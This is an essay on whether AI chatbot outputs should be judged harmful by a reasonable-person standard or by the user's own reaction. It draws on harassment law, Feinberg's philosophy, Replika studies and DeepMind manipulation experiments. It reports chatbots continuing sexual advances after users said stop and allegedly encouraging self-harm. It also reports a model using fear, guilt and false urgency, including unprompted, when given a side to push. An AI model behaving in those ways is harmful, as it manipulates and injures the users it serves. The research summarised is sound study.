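# Judging whether AI chatbot outputs are harmful: the reasonable person or the user's own reaction

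## The two tests and where they disagree

Evaluators testing a model before its release, moderators reviewing reports, officials enforcing a statute, and juries may all have to decide whether an AI chatbot's reply was harmful. They can ask how a reasonable person would take the reply or how the user who received it did take it. The two answers usually match, but when they differ, the decision depends on which question is asked.

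### Three tests

The **objective test** judges an output by how a reasonable person would regard it or be affected by it, regardless of how the user felt. This imagined person, called the reference person, may be an ordinary adult or someone in the user's position, such as a fourteen-year-old. The idea of the reasonable person comes from law, and Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, stresses that the reasonable person is not the average person. For example, the average driver occasionally texts at the wheel, a risk that a reasonable driver would not take. Counting how many users tolerate an output is therefore not enough alone to settle the objective test.

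Negligence law uses the reasonable person to judge the person who acted. Here, as in contract law, the reasonable person is the one receiving the words. Rane recounts a 1907 case in which an employee threatened to quit unless his contract was renewed, and the company's president told him to go ahead and not worry. The president later said he had never meant to renew. The court held the company to the renewal because a reasonable listener would have taken his words as a promise. That approach suits chatbots, since nobody has to work out what a program intended.

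The **user-reaction test** judges an output by how the actual user felt, what they reported or how they behaved. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, used a definition of this kind to identify complaints about the companion chatbot Replika in app-store reviews. The definition covered unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform "which makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated", so it excludes behaviour that makes nobody feel any of those things.

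A **hybrid test** considers both the reasonable person's view and the user's own reaction. A conjunctive hybrid requires both to indicate harm. The US Supreme Court adopted one for workplace harassment in *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), requiring that both a reasonable person and the victim find the environment hostile or abusive. A disjunctive hybrid requires only one of the two. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used roughly this approach to sort 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts from Replika users. It recorded "actual harm" where a user reported harm or expressed sadness, anger or fear, and "potential harm" where the user did neither but the chatbot's behaviour could still lead to bad consequences. It included excerpts with either kind of harm in its collection of harmful incidents.

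### Four users

One common case is a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, that keeps sending sexual messages after the user tells it to stop. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 800 reviews complaining of sexual harassment by Replika. Of these, 177 described persistent misbehaviour, often after the user had plainly said "no" or "stop". Another 85 described safety features that failed. The advances continued even after users downvoted the messages or set the relationship to "friend" or "brother".

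Suppose three adults use such an app, and each has typed "stop" but received more sexual messages. The distressed user feels sick and frightened and cannot sleep. The unbothered user typed "stop" because the subject bored her, rolled her eyes when the messages kept coming, and talked about something else. The habituated user was upset in the first weeks and complained without success, but now, some months later, he scrolls past the messages without noticing them. A fourth person, the unusually sensitive user, has received no sexual messages, but he was badly upset when the chatbot told him that his new haircut sounded nice.

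| | This user objected | This user did not object |
|---|---|---|
| **A reasonable person would object** | Distressed user | Unbothered user; habituated user |
| **A reasonable person would not object** | Unusually sensitive user | None of the four (for example, someone who liked the remark about the haircut) |

The tests agree in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so it hardly matters which one a judge uses there. They disagree in the other two. When the user is unbothered or habituated, the output is harmful under the objective test but not under the user-reaction test. The results are reversed when the user is unusually sensitive.

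The placements in the table depend on how "objected" is defined. Here it means that the user was upset by the messages that came after "stop", or complained about them. If the word "stop" itself counted as the objection, all three recipients of the sexual messages would move into the left-hand column and the disagreement over them would disappear. Zhang and colleagues come close to this definition. Their category of sexual misconduct covers unwanted advances marked by the user's discomfort, refusal or request to stop, so a bored "stop" would probably qualify. Anyone who adopts a user-reaction test has to say which reaction counts and when to look for it, because the habituated user would have been in the left-hand column in her first month.

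A case can also change rows depending on the standard used. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models against a code for social behaviour that they wrote with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. The code prohibits unsolicited praise, flattery and compliments. By that standard, the remark about the haircut is a violation whether or not it upsets anyone, so the case of the unusually sensitive user moves up a row. Such behaviour is common in chatbots: the models broke the flattery rule in 54% of the checks for it. Most people would still say that an ordinary adult has no reason to complain about a compliment on a haircut. That view is compatible with a rule that developers should avoid the habit, because a habit can be worth discouraging even when a single instance hurts no reasonable person.

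### Who judges, and when

Before a chatbot is released, there are no user reactions to consult. Developers look for bad outputs by red-teaming, which Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) describes as a team of people writing queries designed to trigger harmful behaviour. A tester trying to get a sexual message out of a model is pleased when one appears, so her reaction doesn't show whether the message is harmful. Researchers can also invent users. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports tests on Replika and then on Character.ai, another companion service, with nine personas and 25 scenarios; on Character.ai, 35.7% of the responses were harmful. Both products already had many users, but the same method would work on an unreleased one. It still only predicts how a certain kind of person would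 respond, so it is a form of the objective test with a carefully defined reference person.

A complaint in a moderation queue proves that somebody objected, but often little more. Namvarpour and colleagues found that 317 of the 800 Replika reviews were too short to tell what had happened. Silence is harder to interpret, because a moderator can't distinguish between a user who has no grievance, a habituated user who stopped reporting because her earlier reports achieved nothing, and a distressed user who deleted the app. Harassment complaints never rose above 3% of Replika's reviews in any month, but that figure doesn't show how many users received such messages and wrote nothing.

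Court cases usually involve a known injured person. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a suit against OpenAI in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In such a case, the dispute is over what caused the harm and what the company should have done. Hindsight can distort both judgments, because people read a transcript differently when they know how it ended. Rane notes that courts reviewing police use of force take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene for this reason. A jury reading a chat log also needs to set aside what happened later.

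Some cases don't centre on a single injured person. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a state attorney general alleging that the company's chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves. Such a suit concerns what the chatbots told many people, some of whom may not have been bothered by it.

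### One output, a conversation, a design

The tests can also give different answers depending on how much context the judge looks at. In the running example, the same sexual message may be exactly what an adult user wanted if they chose a romantic setting, but it is what the user complained of if it came two turns after they said "stop". A judge who sees only that message cannot apply either test properly.

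The whole conversation provides context that a single message lacks. The Supreme Court took this approach to workplaces in *Harris*, telling judges to look at all the circumstances, including how frequent and severe the conduct was. The facts resemble the chatbot example. Teresa Harris complained to the company's president about his sexual remarks. He apologised and promised to stop, but began again within weeks. A judge who considered only the remark he made then would not know that he had broken his promise.

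Longer exchanges also bring out behaviour that short ones do not. Huang and colleagues first scored replies to opening messages. They then took 229 conversations in which ChatGPT had broken the code in a later reply but not in its first, and had the models answer the later messages. Violation rates rose. Even a full conversation may be too short to show the harm. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models built around users' well-being, describes families who watched weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, rarely with a single catastrophic reply. Someone who judged each message in such a case separately could find them all tolerable and miss the harm they did together.

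Product design also matters. In 93 of the Replika reviews, users complained that the chatbot opened a romantic or sexual exchange and then offered them a paid subscription to continue it. One such message could be a stray output, but the same sequence in many chats suggests that the company either chose it or failed to make a decision about it. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) therefore look for harm in traits of the product, such as a relationship with no natural end. By their definition, a companion harms people if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one.

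Product liability law makes a similar comparison. According to Rane, courts find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the maker passed over a reasonable alternative design. Both tests are objective. A design claim also might not depend on the content of any particular message. *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026) describes a suit over a nine-year-old who allegedly reached a sexual chatbot app through a YouTube advertisement and could download and use it without encountering any age restriction.

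The user-reaction test is harder to apply to a product's design than to a single conversation, which has only one user. Users may react differently to the same design, so whoever applies the test must decide how many objections are enough to call it harmful, and whether a few severe objections outweigh many indifferent reactions.

### The case for each test

The main argument for the objective test is fair notice. A developer can find out in advance what a reasonable person would object to and train a model accordingly, but cannot know the temperament of everyone who will use the app. Rane makes a related point about the common law, which judges build up case by case: rulings on reasonable conduct largely had to follow earlier rulings, so that people had a standard they could understand and follow. The objective test is also consistent, since two users who receive the same message in the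 same circumstances get the same answer.

The objective test also doesn't become more lenient as users get used to harmful outputs. If harm depended on the user's current reaction, a company could improve its record by continuing the same behavior until people stopped minding. Namvarpour and colleagues observe that many Replika users felt uneasy but kept using the app, particularly those who relied on it for emotional support, and argue that such users come to tolerate more over time. Some harms also don't depend on the user's feelings, since a wrong dose of medicine can injure a patient who was grateful for the advice.

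The user's own view also deserves respect, however, because adults may want things from a chatbot that a reasonable stranger would find distasteful. A test that ignores their wishes will count willing people as victims. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) shows how easily this happens. Its labelling prompt, adapted from the one Zhang and colleagues used, defines harmful sexual behaviour as unwanted advances, but then extends the category to sexual talk that the user enjoys. About 48% of its 2,123 conversations fall under that label, which does not separate welcome talk from unwelcome. Huang and colleagues handle this better, because their requirements are defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play.

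However, a user can want conflicting things. Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving him the cigarette satisfies his immediate wish but makes it harder for him to quit. Similarly, a user who says tonight that she does not mind the messages may, on reflection, wish the app had left her alone.

The user-reaction test also allows for individual differences, and there is evidence that ignoring them can make advice look safer than it is for some users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate health and financial advice from three leading chatbots on a seven-point safety scale, first for a generic user and then for users with particular profiles. Advice that scored 5, or "safe", for the generic user scored 3, "somewhat unsafe", for a highly vulnerable one. They conclude that ratings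 made without context assume an "average user" and so hide how much the risk varies. However, the experiment did not measure users' reactions. The ratings changed because the judge had a fuller description of the user, and an objective test can use such a description too, by changing its reference person from an ordinary adult to, say, someone heavily in debt with no family nearby. An objective test can therefore account for much of the difference between users, but it would not cover the man upset by the remark about his haircut unless the description became so detailed that it fit only him.

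## Sorting harms by whether the user's reaction matters

The first step in judging an output is to ask what kind of harm somebody alleges. When an adult complains about crude jokes, the alleged harm is how they made him feel, so it matters whether he minded them. A fake nude picture injures the person it depicts, however much the user enjoyed making it. It helps to ask whether anyone would still be worse off if the user had been entirely content.

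### Harm and offence

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, defines harm as the invasion of an interest. People have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. What he calls welfare interests, such as health and enough money to live on, belong to people whether or not they want them. Ulterior interests are long-range aims, such as writing a book or raising a family, that people have only because they care about them. In his usage only people can invade an interest, so accusing a chatbot of harm means accusing whoever built or used it.

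Whether someone has been harmed is separate from how they feel. A man spends thirty years building an institution, which collapses in disgrace a month before his death. His friends hide the news and he "dies contented". Feinberg thinks the man suffered grievous harm because what he wanted did not happen, even though he believed it had. Someone can also feel bad without being harmed, as when a football fan with no money on the match is miserable about a defeat.

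Offence, by contrast, is an unpleasant state of mind. A passage from Feinberg's later work, reprinted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), lists disgust, shocked sensibilities, irritation, embarrassment, shame and boredom. He describes these as "unhappy but not necessarily harmful". They can become harmful if the distress is bad enough to damage a person's health.

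Of the companion-app users described earlier, the distressed user who cannot sleep has suffered both offence and harm. The man upset by the remark about his haircut was offended but not harmed, provided the upset passes. It is less clear whether the unbothered user was harmed. She was not offended, so any harm must be to some other interest, perhaps an interest in being able to end a sexual conversation by saying so. Feinberg recognises interests that someone can invade unnoticed, such as a landowner's interest in keeping strangers off his land, though he adds that one can doubt whether such interests are rational. People who disagree about whether she was harmed may be disagreeing about whether control over a chat is worth protecting for its own sake.

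Offence can still justify a rule. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg would let the law forbid offensive conduct if almost anyone picked at random would react badly to it and people could not avoid it without unreasonable effort. One person's feelings therefore do not decide what the law forbids. Passengers can escape a naked man on a bus only by getting off, whereas anyone can leave an obscene book closed. An erotic mode that an adult has to switch on is like the book. Sexual messages that continue after the user says "stop" are more like the bus, especially if he would have to give up a companion he relies on to get away from them.

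He does, however, let unreasonable feelings count if nearly everybody shares them. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, object that dislike is never enough without a valid reason. In their example, a stranger irritated by a garish orange tie has no complaint against the wearer, but a host might have one if the wearer came to her birthday party knowing how much she hated the colour. Similarly, the chatbot's remark about the haircut gives the user no grievance, but it would if he had already asked the chatbot not to comment on his looks. Typing "stop" also gives the user a reason to object beyond dislike.

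There is also a practical reason not to act on every report of offence. Simpson (2018) argues in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that regulating offence can produce more of it by encouraging people to become easier to offend.

### Three groups of harm

Some harms consist largely in the user's reaction. Offensive jokes are one example, and unwelcome sexual talk with an adult is another, since another adult may have asked for the same words. Some harms specific to companion apps also fit this description. *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists "relational transgression" among six categories of harmful chatbot behaviour. A chatbot's claim to have been unfaithful can hurt only a user who cares whether it is faithful. For these harms, a judge needs to know how the user reacted, or estimate it well, and can then use the reference person to set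 aside reactions that lack a good reason. Children are an exception. Feinberg treats a choice made with immature judgment as less than fully voluntary, so a child's enjoyment of sexual talk does not make it acceptable.

Other harms can occur without the user noticing. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man that a herbal supplement is safe to take with his heart medicine, and he thanks it and takes both. Feinberg discusses a similar case, in which a Mr Roe asks his doctor for a dangerous drug. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, Feinberg would let the state stop him, because he isn't knowingly choosing to take something harmful. If Roe understands the danger and accepts it for the pleasure, Feinberg is much more reluctant to interfere. The man taking heart medicine is like the first Roe, and his gratitude shows only that he believed what he read. If the chatbot had described the risk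 accurately and he had still taken both, his decision would deserve some respect.

Something similar happens when a chatbot confirms a user's delusion. A woman convinced that her neighbours are sending her coded messages may feel great relief when the chatbot agrees, and put off seeing a doctor as a result. A test based on the user's reaction would miss this harm because she is satisfied with the answer.

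Finally, some harms fall on someone other than the user. If a user asks a chatbot for a fake intimate image of a colleague, his satisfaction with it has no bearing on whether it harms her. On Feinberg's account, her own reaction isn't essential either. He argues that a libel spread about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country would injure him even if he never heard of it, because he has an interest in his reputation as such. Similarly, the fake image can damage the colleague's standing in the office before she learns it exists. Her distress when she finds out is a further injury, and may also be the best evidence of how serious the first one was.

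A judge should assess each alleged harm separately, because a single message can give rise to more than one. For example, an abusive reply may also repeat something the user once said in confidence. Whether the reply offends the user depends on their reaction, but whether it exposes private information does not. The user's indifference to the insult therefore resolves only the complaint about offense.

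### Emotional dependence

Dependence on a companion chatbot does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe it as marked by increasing tolerance, salience and withdrawal. These terms from addiction research mean that the user needs more of the chatbot, thinks about it more, and suffers without it. The user may be happy while the dependence is growing, and the distress can come later, when the company changes or closes the product, as happened when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and when another companion app, SoulMate, shut down.

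Neither the happiness nor the distress shows whether the dependence was harmful. Grief at a shutdown might mean that the attachment had gone too far, or that the company took away something valuable. On Feinberg's account, harm depends on what happens to the user's interests. Losing sleep, money or health sets back a welfare interest whether or not the user minds. Harm to friendship and romance is harder to judge, because how much a person loses depends partly on what he wants from life. A woman who hopes to marry but has spent every evening for a year with a chatbot has lost something by her own standards, while a widower who only wants some company after dinner may have lost nothing. Feinberg rejects the idea that a person is harmed merely by falling short of an ideal he does not share, so finding chatbot romance a sad way to live does not show that it harms the widower.

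This approach relies on the individual user's goals, while a user-reaction test usually records his mood. One weakness is that months with a companion app may change what a person wants, so his present goals may partly result from using it. In Feinberg's view, compulsion and clouded judgment make a choice less voluntary, which gives a judge some reason to discount what a heavily dependent user says he wants. What the user wanted before he started, or says he wants after some time away from the app, is probably better evidence, though it will often be hard to get.

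### Manipulation as process and as outcome

Manipulation can also go unnoticed. A further problem is that an attempt may fail and leave the user no worse off. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. It defines an output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do, by exploiting mental biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. This test is objective because it depends on likely effects, so an output can be manipulative even if a particular user saw through it.

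The same paper separates process harm, the wrong done by the way an output tries to influence someone, from outcome harm, the damage that follows. Each can occur without the other. If a chatbot tells a woman that her friends will despise her unless she buys a course, and she laughs and closes the app, there is process harm but no outcome harm. Honest persuasion can also lead to outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

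The usual argument for counting the failed attempt as a harm is that manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason, and so fails to respect her autonomy whether or not it works. Other considerations may outweigh that wrong, but they don't remove it. The woman who laughed seems to have lost nothing, however, so her case fits Feinberg's definition of harm badly. He faces a similar difficulty with interference that does a person very little damage, and suggests falling back on the principle that violating autonomy can be seriously wrong even when the harm is trivial. "Process wrong" might therefore be a more accurate name. Under either name, a judge who accepts the argument can object to the output even if it does no damage. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

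### The Google DeepMind experiments

If manipulative outputs reliably changed people's minds, the distinction between process and outcome would matter less in practice, because an evaluator could count the attempts and infer the effects. Google DeepMind tested this in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, March 2026).

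Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they rated their support for a proposal, in finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. About a third, the control group, read information cards. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Under "explicit steering", the researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

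The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a slanted conversation with slanted reading. They do not show what would have happened to people whom nobody tried to influence.

The researchers measured process harm by how often the model's responses contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, which they call propensity. The cues include appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group). As a stand-in for outcome harm, they measured efficacy, which covers whether participants moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale they already favoured, whether they switched sides, and whether they then acted on their view. For instance, participants could sign a petition, ask to see a financial adviser, or give up part of a small bonus to make a donation, an investment or a purchase.

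The instructions made a large difference to what the model wrote. In the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted cues, 30.3% of responses contained one under explicit steering and 8.8% without it. In simulated conversations, where a language model played the participant, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, and only 1.9% when the model was instructed simply to help the participant decide. A model with a side to promote thus seems to use some manipulation even when nobody asks it to.

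The effects on people followed a different pattern. The table gives the share of participants whose belief changed, calculated from the study's published counts.

| | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
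| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Both kinds of conversation changed more minds on public policy than the cards did. The two kinds did not differ significantly from each other, even though one contained more than three times as many responses with cues. Petition signing followed the same pattern, with rates of 40% and 39% for the conversations and 34% for the cards. Donations did not differ significantly between any of the conditions.

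In finance, the model was far more effective than the cards, and people who talked to it were also more likely to invest their bonus. Explicit steering was more effective than non-explicit steering on one measure, strengthening an existing view. Requests for an adviser did not differ significantly.

The health results were the least consistent. The model without manipulative instructions was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's views, and no better at getting them to switch. The model told to manipulate persuaded more people to switch than either the cards or the other model. People's actions did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model duller to talk to, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on those topics. The health cards, which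 the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were also unusually persuasive.

Telling a model to manipulate made a clear difference to beliefs about health and some difference in finance, but none that the researchers could detect on policy. They did not count cues in finance or health, so the finding that many more cues brought no more influence comes only from the policy experiments.

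### Judging by the attempt or by the effect

Judging the policy conversations only by their effect would give the two versions of the model similar scores, even though one manipulated people far more often. It would also risk treating honest persuasion as harmful. Under non-explicit steering, more than nine in ten responses contained no manipulative cue, yet people still changed their minds. Much of that influence may have come from ordinary argument, or just from talking a subject through. The researchers call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because it cannot separate manipulation from honest persuasion.

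Asking the participants would not have helped much either. After the policy conversations, but before learning the study's purpose, they rated the model's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 with explicit steering and 4.25 without it. They rated the manipulative version as slightly less balanced, at 3.50 against 3.70, but a moderator could learn little about any one conversation from such a small gap.

Counting cues has the opposite weakness: it is a poor measure of influence. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. A model might turn to guilt when a participant is already resisting, for example, which would make guilt look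 ineffective even if it worked. Still, a tally that weights every cue equally could misjudge which conversations had the most effect.

The cues are also hard to identify. The researchers used a language model to label them. It agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of mostly borderline cases. On such cases, experts agreed weakly with the model, and agreed with lay raters no more often than chance would predict. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large for labelling errors to explain, but a verdict on a single borderline message deserves much less confidence.

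Even the effects depended on the country and on what the researchers measured. Indian participants strengthened their views on policy and health less often than British or American participants, but were more willing to sign, donate or pay. A judge would therefore rank the countries in opposite orders depending on whether they looked only at beliefs or at behaviour.

The study provides the least evidence about outcome harm. The researchers define it as a change of belief or behaviour that is bad for the person, but they measured only the change. Someone the model persuaded to choose the safer fund may have been better off. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious and the stakes were a few dollars at most, because it would have been unethical to cause real harm. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, King (2026) also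 warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The experiments did not cover companionship, romance or mental health, where a user may talk to the same chatbot every day for months and the influence may build up in steps too small to notice.

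## Asking both questions: the model from workplace harassment law

Workplace harassment law offers a useful model for harms that depend largely on the user's reaction, such as unwelcome sexual talk. Since 1993, US courts have asked both how the victim reacted and how a reasonable person would have reacted. Their decisions show how a conjunctive hybrid test, which requires both standards to be met, works in practice and which complaints it rejects.

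### What a worker has to prove

The claim rests on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating in the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII does not mention harassment, but judges reasoned that sufficiently bad treatment changes a person's working conditions, and that this is discrimination if it happens because of their sex or race. Lawyers call the result a hostile work environment.

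According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Harassment?* (2026), a worker generally has to prove that:

- a protected characteristic, such as her sex, motivated the treatment;
- she herself regarded the environment as abusive; and
- a reasonable person would also regard it as abusive, because the treatment was severe or pervasive.

The conduct must also have been unwelcome, and the employee needs a legal basis for holding her employer responsible for it. The conduct can be either severe or pervasive and need not be both. One sexual assault can be severe enough, and milder mistreatment can be pervasive if it happens every day.

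State law often follows the same pattern. *State Regulation of Sexual Harassment*, by Hopkirk, Hagani and colleagues, counts 48 states whose statutes expressly or implicitly prohibit sexual harassment in private workplaces, and notes that many state courts look to the federal cases for guidance.

### How the Supreme Court built the test

The threshold comes from the US Supreme Court's *Meritor Savings Bank, FSB v. Vinson* (1986). Mechelle Vinson, who worked at a bank branch, testified that her manager had sex with her 40 or 50 times over several years and raped her several times. She said she first agreed to sex because she feared losing her job. He denied all of it. The bank argued that Title VII covered only tangible economic losses, and nobody disputed that Vinson had earned her promotions on merit.

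The Court rejected the bank's argument, but it said harassment breaks the law only if it is "severe or pervasive" enough to alter the conditions of the victim's employment and create an abusive working environment. An ethnic insult that offends an employee doesn't do that by itself.

Lower courts then disagreed about how much harm a victim had to show, and some required a serious effect on her psychological well-being. The Supreme Court settled the point in *Harris v. Forklift Systems*, whose majority opinion appears in Saylor Academy's *A Sample Case of Workplace Hostility*. Before the broken promise described earlier, Teresa Harris had put up with more than two years of remarks from the company's president, Charles Hardy. He suggested in front of colleagues that the two of them go to a Holiday Inn to negotiate her raise, and he asked her and other women to take coins out of his front trouser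 pocket. The trial court called it a close case and accepted that a reasonable woman would have taken offence. It ruled against Harris because it found the conduct was not bad enough to seriously affect her psychological well-being.

The justices unanimously held that this was the wrong standard. If the environment "would reasonably be perceived, and is perceived, as hostile or abusive", the victim need not show psychological injury as well. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor described this as a middle path between punishing anything offensive and waiting for a nervous breakdown. Judges should look at all the circumstances, which may include:

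- how often the conduct happened;
- how severe it was;
- whether it was physically threatening or humiliating, or merely an offensive remark; and
- whether it unreasonably interfered with the employee's work.

No single factor is essential. Psychological harm still counts as evidence, particularly of whether the victim really did find the environment abusive.

O'Connor conceded that the test could not be mathematically precise. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result, but wrote in a separate opinion that "abusive" was not a clear standard, and that adding "objectively" or appealing to a reasonable person did not make it clearer. He worried that juries would have little to guide them. He accepted the test anyway because he knew of no alternative more faithful to the statute.

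Scalia wrote the US Supreme Court's next major opinion on the subject, *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998). Joseph Oncale, who worked in an eight-man crew on an oil platform, alleged that three of the men had subjected him to humiliating sexual acts in front of the others, and that one had threatened to rape him. The lower courts held that a man could not sue over harassment by male colleagues. The Supreme Court disagreed, but said its ruling would not turn Title VII into a "general civility code", for two reasons. The worker has to prove discrimination because of sex, which sexual language alone does not establish. The conduct must also be objectively offensive enough to alter the conditions of his job.

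For that second point, Scalia told judges and juries to consider the social context. A football coach who smacks a player on the buttocks as he runs onto the field has not created an abusive environment, but the coach's secretary could reasonably find the same smack abusive in the office. This partly answers Scalia's earlier worry because jurors now know what to look at, but they still have to decide how bad conduct must be to count as abusive.

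### What each half excludes

A worker who did not find the environment abusive has no claim, however appalled other people would be. The Court's reason in *Harris*, which was specific to the statute, was that conduct has not actually altered the conditions of the victim's employment if she does not perceive the environment as abusive.

The reasonable person test rules out claims from workers who take serious offence at something trivial. It also sets a minimum level of seriousness, so a worker whose reaction was ordinary can lose too. For example, a reasonable person might well dislike hearing two crude jokes from a colleague in a year without finding the workplace abusive. Anyone who borrows the test therefore has to ask how bad the conduct was as well as whether a reasonable person would mind it.

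Appeal decisions described by the Congressional Research Service show roughly where courts have drawn the line.

| Conduct | Severe or pervasive enough? |
|---|---|
| One rape by a co-worker | Yes |
| Taunts several times a day aimed at a transgender prison guard, some over the prison radio | Yes, if proved |
| Sexist comments up to three times a week, with sexually explicit graffiti on every shift | Could be |
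| At least 18 sexist or sexual comments by a supervisor in under a year | Could be |
| One battery and two offensive remarks in six months | No |
| Three isolated incidents in nine months | No |
| Bible verses and gifts such as pink nail polish, sent to a man after he came out as gay | No |

The numbers do not form a scale, because each court also weighed who was responsible and where the harassment happened. In the prison case, the judges thought a jury could find the taunting severe as well as pervasive, partly because supervisors joined in and the work was dangerous. Courts also sometimes reach different results on similar facts.

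The outcome of most claims depends on the objective half of the test, and courts regularly dismiss claims that fail it. One likely reason is that people seldom sue over conduct that did not bother them, so the worker's own perception is rarely in serious doubt. She can also testify to how she felt, whereas a judge assesses severity by comparing her account with earlier cases, and may be able to do so before a trial.

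### The dispute over the reasonable woman

Two years before *Harris*, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, tried to say more about who the reference person should be in *Ellison v. Brady* (1991). Kerry Ellison worked at a tax office in California and sat about twenty feet from Sterling Gray, a colleague she barely knew. After she turned down his invitations, he handed her a note saying that he had cried over her. Frightened, she asked another colleague to tell him to leave her alone. Gray then sent her a three-page letter in which he referred repeatedly to sex, described "watching" her from afar, and promised to write again. The trial court thought his conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial" and dismissed the case.

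All three appeal judges thought the dismissal was wrong, but they split two to one over the standard to apply. The majority held that the test was whether a reasonable woman, or a reasonable man if the victim was male, would find the conduct severe or pervasive enough. One reason was that if courts asked only whether reasonable people behave in a certain way, harassers could carry on merely because the practice was common. Another was that women are much more likely than men to be victims of sexual assault, so a woman may sensibly wonder whether mild harassment will lead to violence. The majority feared that a standard that ignored sex would tend to reflect men's experience.

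They still wanted an objective test, to protect employers from the complaints of "the rare hyper-sensitive employee". In their view, Ellison was not such an employee, because a reasonable woman who had asked a man to stop and then received that letter could have been just as frightened.

Judge Albert Stephens wanted the case to go to trial but dissented from the new standard. He argued that Title VII calls for a standard that applies to everyone, and suggested words such as "victim", "target" or "person". He thought that men can understand how conduct affects women, and that the majority had assumed otherwise without evidence. He asked what would happen if a man and a woman complained about the same conditions in the same office. He also worried that focusing on the victim could put her on trial, as defence lawyers had done to women in rape cases.

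Another weakness of the standard is that women disagree with one another. The majority acknowledged this but believed that many women share concerns that men do not. A juror still has to decide which women's views count as reasonable. A neutral standard does not avoid this difficulty. Burns (2017) reports that people questioned how a jury would work out the view of a "gender-neutral person", since no juror is one.

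In *Oncale*, the US Supreme Court told courts to use "a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position". That wording can cover most of what mattered in Ellison's case without a separate standard for each sex. Her position included being a woman, being watched by a near-stranger, and having asked him to stop without success. The wording leaves open which facts about a person belong to her position. The argument about sexual assault suggests a sensible limit, which is to include a fact if it changes what the conduct threatens or does to her, and to leave out a mere tendency to take offence. Under that limit, a chatbot user's age would count, and so would a history of self-harm if the chatbot encouraged self-harm, but the touchiness of the man with the new haircut would not.

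### How British law combines the two questions

In Britain, section 26 of the *Equality Act 2010* covers unwanted conduct that has "the purpose or effect" of violating a person's dignity or creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them. The conduct must be sexual or relate to a characteristic such as race or disability. To decide whether the conduct had that effect, a tribunal must take into account the person's perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for it to have that effect.

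British judges have not read the list of factors as allowing great distress to make up for a rather weak reason, though such a list would normally let a tribunal trade one factor against another. Their approach goes back to the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Richmond Pharmacology v. Dhaliwal* (2009), a case under an earlier race discrimination law. After Miss Dhaliwal, a British project manager of Indian origin, gave notice, her manager told her that they would probably bump into each other again "unless you are married off in India". A tribunal found that the manager had not meant to cause racial offence, but that the remark had violated her dignity and that it was reasonable for her to feel that way. It awarded her £1,000.

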